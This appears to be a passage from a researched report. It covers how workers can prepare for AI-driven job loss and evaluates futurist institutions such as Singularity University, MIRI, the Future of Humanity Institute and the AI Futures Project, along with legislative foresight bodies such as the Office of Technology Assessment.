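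Savings give people time to find a better job instead of taking the first one, but they don't replace a lost career. A worker who earns $60,000 and has saved half a year's pay has $30,000. If he finds a new job at once but earns 25% less, his savings cover the difference for two years. On Davis and von Wachter's figures, his total loss would be about $84,000 even in a good labour market. Shares may also help, because profits could grow while wages lag, as they did during the Engels pause. But only people with money to spare can buy many, and prices can crash.

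One option is to choose work that AI complements, since employment in such occupations was flat or rising in the payroll data. But the statistically clear gains went to workers over 40, and the pattern became mixed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues used newer data on how people use AI. A task that a person does with AI's help one year may also be one that AI does alone the next. Demand for some kinds of work changes very quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Choosing a job that teaches several skills is probably safer than guessing which occupation AI won't displace. Beginners also benefit from working near experienced colleagues. At the large company that Emanuel and her co-authors studied, people who sat beside their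 teammates received more feedback, and the youngest lost the most when they were apart.

Keeping up social ties, including with acquaintances, may help people find new work if AI takes over their jobs. Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) analysed experiments on about 20 million users of LinkedIn, a networking site, in which the site varied whom it suggested as new contacts. Fairly weak ties, such as acquaintances with a few friends in common, led to more new jobs than close ones. Contacts in other lines of work may matter more with AI, because a translator's closest colleagues could all be looking for work at the same time.

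Health matters because losing a job can be dangerous. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania, death rates rose by 50% to 100% in the year after they lost their jobs and were still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. Good habits and supportive friends may reduce the harm, but they did not test this. Money worries were probably part of the cause, and exercise does not replace lost income.

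### Influencing what happens

A few people have unusual influence because of where they work. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing put a subject their companies had mostly avoided on the political agenda. Engineers, nurses and civil servants can also report failures, refuse to approve work they haven't checked, or join the bodies that write rules for their profession.

Everyone else can vote and contact politicians, which has more effect than many people think. Bergan and Cole (2015) arranged for voters to call randomly chosen Michigan state legislators about a bill against school bullying. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. AI bills are harder to influence because large companies lobby on them and party leaders take positions. But many legislators don't yet have firm views on automated AI research, so a few dozen well-informed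 calls could still make a difference. People tend to neglect this kind of influence because it doesn't affect their own income next year.

### Where private preparation stops

A few days of water, food, medicine and cash would help a household through a short emergency, such as a cyberattack that shut down the power grid or the banks. These supplies would do little against an engineered virus that spread for a year, and nothing against a permanent loss of control over AI. Protection against such failures has to come from public action, because no family can inspect a data centre or stop a government from using AI to stay in power.

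Even for income, people do better by sharing the risk. Suppose one worker in 20 will lose $100,000 because of AI and nobody knows who. Each worker who prepares alone has to save $100,000 to be safe, but an insurance scheme needs only $5,000 from each. If half of all workers lose that much at once, the scheme needs $50,000 from each, which many can't pay. Private insurers avoid risks that affect everyone at the same time. A government could still cover the losses if it is able to tax those who gain from AI.

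Public policy seems to affect how much people lose financially when they lose a job. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023) compared seven European countries and found that displaced workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much of their earnings as those in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because they were less likely to find new jobs. The countries differ in many ways, so policy can't explain all of this gap. Better evidence comes from an American wage insurance scheme. When older workers took a lower-paid job after losing theirs, it paid them part of the difference for up to two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers just above and just below the minimum age of 50. Those who qualified found work faster and earned more in the long run, and the scheme may have paid for itself. Wage insurance also doesn't require anyone to predict which skills AI won't replace,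 as choosing a training course does.

Insurance also reaches people who can't prepare privately. Only about 55% of American adults told the Federal Reserve in 2024 that they had savings to cover three months of expenses. Manning and Aguirre (2026) estimate that most American workers in highly exposed occupations have fairly good means of adapting, such as savings and transferable skills, but that about 6 million do not, most of them women in clerical and administrative jobs. A clerk with no savings can't take six months off for a course unless somebody else pays her rent. Degrees don't protect everyone equally. According to NCRC's *Black and Hispanic College Graduates Face a Tougher Job Market* (2026), unemployment among Black graduates more than doubled from its low in March 2024, while among white graduates it rose by 36% from a low in 2022.

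## What have Singularity University and other futurist institutions contributed?

Long before 2026, several institutions tried to get leaders to think further ahead about technology. Singularity University, a Californian company that sells short courses to executives, is the best known of those that use the word "singularity". It probably made many business leaders more aware of rapid technological change, but nobody seems to have measured whether they prepared better as a result. Smaller research groups wrote more detailed forecasts and plans for an intelligence explosion, but had no authority to carry out the plans.

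### From summer school to company

The idea for Singularity University came from Peter Diamandis, the space entrepreneur behind the X Prize competitions. After reading *The Singularity Is Near*, he proposed a new kind of university to Ray Kurzweil, according to Singularity University's *Who founded Singularity?*. They thought existing education left leaders unable to keep up with technology. They held a founding conference on 20 September 2008 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, and NASA then leased space there to the school. NASA (2009) first listed the centre's director among the founders, then clarified that he had only hosted the conference and offered advice.

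Kurzweil announced Singularity University at the TED conference in February 2009. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009) describes a nine-week summer programme meant to help people understand fast-moving technologies and apply them to "humanity's grandest challenges". Scientific American's *Singularity University* gives an expected enrolment of about 40 students in the first summer and 120 in the next, with ten fields of study, including policy, law and ethics. NASA's announcement also mentions a three-day course for chief executives and a ten-day course for managers, so the school planned to teach executives from the start.

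Students at Singularity University had to design a project that could help a billion people within ten years, and some projects became companies. According to Fortune's *A different kind of incubator* (2013), the first summer produced four, including the car-sharing company Getaround. Start-ups that gave the school a 3% stake received office space, mentoring and permanent access to its alumni network.

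Singularity University began as a non-profit. In 2012 it started converting to a benefit corporation, a company that may make a profit but must also pursue a public benefit. The new company took over the name in 2013. It is not an accredited university.

In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported allegations of sexual assault, embezzlement and discrimination at Singularity University, and said that Google had ended its annual grant of $1.5 million. The chief executive, Rob Nail, replied in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018) that many of the accusations concerned the earlier non-profit. He said that Google had reduced its support for the summer programme only after the school decided to postpone and redesign it, and that the postponement had also led to 14 job losses. He denied that the company tolerated discrimination or impropriety, and cited outside audits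 of its employment practices without naming the auditors. In November 2019 Nail left and the company planned to cut about 60 jobs, according to *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*, Slashdot's summary of another Bloomberg report.

By November 2026 Singularity University described its business as executive education. Its *Education for exponential times* lists a five-day executive programme, custom courses for companies and a three-day course on biotechnology, but no summer school. The five-day programme takes up to 120 people at a hotel in Mountain View and costs $15,900 per person, excluding travel and accommodation. A full cohort would bring in about $1.9 million.

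### Thinking in exponentials

Singularity University's central lesson is that many technologies improve by a constant factor each year, so people who expect equal gains each year react too late. Diamandis teaches this as six stages, the "six Ds". Once a product becomes digital, its growth is at first deceptive, because doubling a tiny number still gives a tiny number. The product then disrupts existing businesses, dematerialises (as when a phone replaces a camera), becomes very cheap and reaches almost everyone. His usual example is Kodak, where an engineer built a digital camera of only 0.01 megapixels in 1975. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2012, after digital photography had destroyed much of its film business.

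A hypothetical example shows why the deceptive stage matters. Suppose AI can do 1% of the tasks in an occupation, up from 0.5% a year ago. A labour ministry that expects another 0.5 percentage points each year will predict full automation in 198 years. If the share keeps doubling every year, full automation will take less than seven. A retraining scheme that takes five years to set up will then be ready in time if the ministry starts now. If the ministry waits four years, until AI can do 16% of the tasks, the scheme will be more than two years late.

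The numbers used to teach this lesson are not always careful. *Education for exponential times* credits Kurzweil with working out that the next 100 years will hold 20,000 years of technological change, and explains that this is twice the distance from the birth of agriculture to the birth of the internet. Kurzweil's figure assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it ends with, a century holds

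10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460

years of progress at the starting rate. Counting each decade at the rate it begins with gives half as much. But these are years at the pace of about 2000, when Kurzweil made the calculation. By the same method, the whole twentieth century held only about 20 such years, and everything before it added almost nothing. The coming century would therefore bring about a thousand times as much progress as all history up to 2000, not twice as much. Neither version is easy to check, because nobody has an agreed unit of technological progress. An executive would learn more from the doubling time of one technology that affects her company.

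### Exponential organisations

Salim Ismail, the school's first executive director, applied the same idea to management in *Exponential Organizations* (2014), written with Michael Malone and Yuri van Geest. They define an exponential organisation as one with at least ten times the impact of its peers, because it organises itself around rapidly improving technologies. It has a very ambitious purpose. It hires people as needed, borrows assets instead of owning them, relies on algorithms and outside communities, experiments constantly and lets staff act without asking their superiors. Airbnb, which rents out millions of rooms without owning hotels, is a typical example.

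The theory has a weakness common in business books. Ismail and his co-authors looked mainly at companies that had grown quickly to find what they had in common, so they could easily miss companies that had the same traits and failed. Quirky, an invention company they praised, filed for bankruptcy the year after the book came out.

Some of these habits would help a public institution, especially running small experiments and letting staff act on a warning immediately. Others would fit badly. If a food-safety agency handed inspections to volunteers, for example, it would be harder to say who was responsible for a mistake. Companies can also grow exponentially by leaving others to check their output, and checking is the bottleneck that software companies using AI have run into.

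Danaylov (2015), who blogs about the singularity, complained in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* that Singularity University did not follow its own advice. He pointed out that it flew people to a classroom and kept hundreds of lecture videos private for fear of losing paying students. He says Ismail himself agreed that the school was not an exponential organisation. Online courses came ten years later, when Singularity University (2025) announced an "Exponential Primer".

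### Do the courses make leaders act earlier?

The best argument for the courses is that leaders who understand compounding start preparing sooner. In the retraining example, a minister who acts at 1% instead of 16% gains four years. The pandemic experiments with Americans in March 2020 offer some support, because people who learned not to assume linear growth supported social distancing more strongly. Senior people who change their minds can also fund a response, which the participants in those experiments could not.

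But understanding exponential growth doesn't guarantee caution. In February 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that Abundance 360, a programme that Diamandis led within the Singularity group, had held a mostly maskless conference in Santa Monica in breach of a stay-at-home order. COVID-19 then spread among attendees. A single event cannot settle the question, but its organisers were experienced teachers of exponential growth, and infections were the most familiar example at the time.

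Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of whether the courses change what people do, and the company's own evidence is weak. Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* reports that 92% of attendees say the programme had a positive impact on their personal or professional development, and 80% say they could apply what they learned at work. *Education for exponential times* instead gives 92% as the share of alumni who recommend the company. Neither page states how many people answered or when. People who have paid $15,900 for five enjoyable days with interesting colleagues may also rate the programme generously.

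The company's student counts are also hard to reconcile. It says its executive programme has more than 15,000 alumni, which would take 125 full cohorts of 120, or about seven a year since 2009, but it lists only two cohorts for 2027. The total probably includes people from other courses, since *Education for exponential times* uses the same number for "program alumni". Singularity University's *What our Alumni have to say* claims more than 200,000 leaders, who may include conference audiences.

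If Singularity University had twice as many qualified applicants as places, it could easily run a fair test of whether its programme helps organisations prepare. It could admit 120 of 240 applicants at random, and a year later independent researchers could check which organisations had written and rehearsed a plan for an AI failure. If 30% of the organisations that were not admitted had done so, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 48% among those that were.

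Singularity University can also be judged by its goal of helping a billion people. Danaylov reasoned that if the number helped had doubled every year to reach a billion in year ten, it should have been 125 million after seven years, and he thought the school was nowhere near that. He could not name one grand challenge on which it had made a measurable difference. His talk was a polemic without data, and it would be hard to trace what former students achieved through people they met there. But the company set the goal itself, and in June 2021 it restated the goal as a billion people "over the next five years" (Singularity University, 2021). That period ended in June 2026, and the company still gives the number of alumni on its main public pages instead of the number of people helped.

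### What leaders hear about governance

A leader who understands exponential growth could use that knowledge only to enter a market sooner, and Singularity's current executive programme gives far more attention to such opportunities than to controlling AI. *The Singularity Executive Program* describes 25 sample sessions from its latest cohort, on subjects such as finance, food, energy and the "Silicon Valley mindset". None of the session titles mentions regulation or loss of control over AI.

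Some sessions come close. One treats AI and computer chips as fields in which nations compete for power. In another, participants build an AI system and study the gap between what they intended and what they made, which is a small version of the alignment problem. In a third, teams work through a simulated decision in which a critical assumption fails, then revisit the decision on the last day under changed conditions. This exercise resembles the rehearsals that organisations need, although it is about space technology.

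An earlier cohort heard more about public rules. Singularity University's *April 2026 Cohort* includes a previous agenda of about 23 sessions, including some on the future of governance, ethical negotiation and AI policy. It also lists 13% of participants as working in government. In a typical cohort of 100, that is 13 people who might apply a lesson to public institutions. Session titles are an imperfect guide, since a speaker can discuss loss of control in a general talk on AI. But little on either timetable seems designed to help a minister decide when to restrict an AI company's research.

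### The institute that sold its summit

The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on a different problem from Singularity University despite the similar name. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but within a few years it was mainly trying to prevent such AI from causing a disaster. The forum post *The Singularity Wars* argues that Singularity University's work had little to do with the singularity even as Kurzweil defines it, because the school taught next-generation technology rather than the point at which technology transforms human life. Yudkowsky called this "technoyay". A commenter expected the school to object that it was helping people take part in the acceleration that leads to Kurzweil's singularity.

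The Singularity Institute launched the annual Singularity Summit with Kurzweil in 2006. The event suited Singularity University better than the institute, because most speakers talked about whatever technology interested them and only a few discussed an intelligence explosion. Singularity University (2012) announced in December that it had bought the Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two. Under its new name, MIRI (2013) wrote that it had also passed its rationality training to a separate organisation and would now do only research.

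Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had already used the 2010 Summit to approach the investor Peter Thiel, who then helped fund their new company, DeepMind. The institute had not planned this. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, partly by getting people interested in it. Altman was teasing an opponent, but the Summit did help DeepMind get funded. People who learn that superhuman AI is possible may decide to build it before they commit to controlling it.

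About ten years after it sold the Summit, MIRI went back to trying to persuade the public. MIRI (2025) says it has one team that warns the public and decision-makers, and another that works on the international coordination it thinks is needed to stop the race to superintelligence.

### Nineteen years at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute took an academic approach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford University in 2005 with three years of funding, and it lasted until 2024. Its philosophers, computer scientists and economists studied large questions about civilisation, including threats to human survival. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the problem of controlling advanced AI to a wide audience, including the founders of AI companies.

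The clearest practical contribution of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute may be the people it trained. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the institute and became independent in 2021. Jade Leung, who helped set up the centre, later became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, so some of this expertise reached government. It is hard to say how much credit the Oxford institute deserves, because talented people might have reached similar jobs without it. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, calls his final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an epitaph and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

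The Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term future, closed after less than twenty years with its work unfinished. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and later decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough quotes the institute's complaint of "increasing administrative headwinds".

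### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's forecasts are the easiest to grade because he gave dates, but graders disagree widely. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. The table compares several attempts to grade the forecasts.

| Grader | What they graded | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself (2010) | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong (2013) | Predictions for 2009 | About half |
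| Volunteers recruited by Armstrong (2020) | 105 statements about 2019 | About a quarter |
| The programmer Dan Luu (2022) | A selection of predictions | About 7% |

Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously, rating 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86% of the total. In 2012, the Forbes writer Alex Knapp rated a dozen of the predictions for 2009 and found most of them wrong. Kurzweil replied that Knapp had chosen a small part of the list and misread some of it. Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, tried to avoid biased ratings by dividing the work among people who had no reputation at stake. In 2020, 34 of them rated statements on a scale from true to false and judged more than half of those about 2019 plainly false.

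Vague wording explains part of the disagreement, but timing explains more. For example, Kurzweil expected people to routinely use phones that translate speech by 2009, and these phones became common years later. A strict grader marks this prediction as false. A government that prepared for it would have wasted some money by starting early, but it would have been preparing for a technology that did arrive. The dates matter more for preparations that don't last, such as trained staff and stockpiled masks.

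Kurzweil also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him or separate his bold predictions from his safe ones. His boldest prediction, made in 1999 and still open, is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which it must convince people in conversation that it is human. Many researchers at the time thought this was decades too early. After the progress of the last few years, it looks much more reasonable than his list for 2019, which suggests that his method works better for computing than for how people live with it. Luu graded several futurists and came to a harsher view, finding that those who knew a particular field well did far better than those who applied one big idea, such as exponential progress, to everything.

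Expert forecasts about AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues, including researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but the same chance of machines taking over every occupation was about 120 years away. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, yet a planner who relied on the second could have justified waiting about 75 years longer.

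### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has been more open about its errors than most futurists. In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. They compared each quantitative measure with its path in the scenario and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best AI would score 85% on a test of software repair by mid-2025, but real systems scored about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

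*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and placed the arrival of an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 23 months become about 35, and the date moves to March 2028. But by November 2026 the group put actual progress five months ahead of its scenario. The February grading mostly used benchmarks and other public figures for 2025, while the November estimate used METR's evidence from Anthropic. The group did both calculations itself, so its choice of measures may have affected either result.

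In June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist titotal had criticized the reasoning behind the group's dates. In one version of the group's model, each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, AI in the model reaches any level of ability within 45 months, even if it starts out almost useless. The forecast therefore depended much more on the assumed 10% than on how capable AI was at the time. The group corrected some errors and later replaced the model, but still expected progress to speed up.

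Kokotajlo's earlier record is better than this dispute suggests. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario that anticipated AI systems that reason step by step, American limits on chip exports to China and $100 million training runs. He might have been lucky, and people tend to remember the forecasts that succeed. It is still reasonable to use his group's dates to test whether a plan could cope with rapid progress, but unwise to treat them as a timetable.

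### Plans that someone could use

MIRI's governance team went beyond forecasting and wrote the text of an international agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. The agreement would limit the computing power used for training, and inspectors would track advanced chips to check compliance. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) presents the agreement as a demonstration that a global halt is possible.

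The draft agreement saves time even for people who reject it. Diplomats who wanted a weaker agreement could change its thresholds and keep its inspection methods, and critics can object to particular clauses. It does much less to make governments want an agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. However well an agreement is drafted, governments would still be tempted to keep developing AI while a rival slows down.

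Forethought, a small research organisation in Oxford, works on questions that need answering before a treaty, such as how fast an intelligence explosion could be and which decisions cannot wait for better AI. Its researchers publish their assumptions and formulas, so others can change a value and see which conclusions still hold. Most of its estimates cannot be checked yet because they depend on events that have not happened. Its advice to governments is also quite general. For example, it says each grand challenge needs a few experts, but officials would still have to find the money, write the job descriptions and decide whom the experts may call.

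The AI Futures Project turns its forecasts into stories and war games, which busy people are more likely to finish than a technical paper. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told The New York Times that he had read its scenario *AI 2027*. Few futurists reach such a powerful reader. But his government later rejected a slowdown, and although he now sits on the Super Intelligence Force, he has no obligation to use what he read.

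### Foresight inside a legislature

Two legislatures tried to make foresight more available to lawmakers. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. The office produced about 750 reports and usually offered several options instead of recommending one, which helped both parties trust it. A 1983 report found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress prohibited most private employers from using them this way.

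Major reports often took more than a year, and members of Congress complained that some arrived after the debate had ended. But the office closed mainly because the new Republican majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending, and stopped the funding in 1995. An advisory office is easy to cut because voters rarely notice when advice prevents a mistake.

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are members of parliament, so people who vote on laws also study technology. The government has to send parliament a report on the future in each four-year term, and the committee prepares parliament's response. It has also commissioned surveys of about 100 technologies that could change Finnish society. In 2021 its members questioned AI characters built on GPT-3.

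The committee gives long-term questions a regular place in parliament, but it seldom handles bills and has no emergency budget. When Finland needed medical masks in spring 2020, they came from the National Emergency Supply Agency, which had money and warehouses. The four-year cycle of government reports is also slow for frontier AI. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, about 30 will do so between reports.

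The table gives a separate judgement on each kind of contribution.

| Institution | Awareness | Forecasts | Usable plans | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity University | Wide among executives | Relied heavily on Kurzweil's, which have a mixed record | Exercises for companies | None |
| MIRI | Early and influential, but also drew people into building AI | Warnings that are hard to score | A draft treaty | None |
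| Future of Humanity Institute | Strong among researchers and AI companies | Useful surveys with unstable answers | Helped to start AI governance as a field | None, though a former researcher reached a government institute |
| Forethought | Mainly among specialists | Explicit but mostly untested | General priorities | None |
| AI Futures Project | Reached the vice president | Detailed, openly graded and disputed | Scenarios for war games | None |
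| Office of Technology Assessment | Strong in Congress | Seldom its main task | Options for particular laws | Advisory, until 1995 |
| Committee for the Future | Regular in parliament | Broad surveys of technology | Questions for the government to answer | Some influence, but little control over bills or money |

Congress could quickly revive one of these institutions, the Office of Technology Assessment, because it never repealed the law that created it. It would only have to fund the office again and appoint its board. The old office cost about $22 million a year, or roughly $47 million in 2026 prices, which is less than the $84 million that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI. A revived office would need a faster way of working alongside its old one, so that it could brief members within days of a report such as METR's and still spend a year on questions that change slowly.
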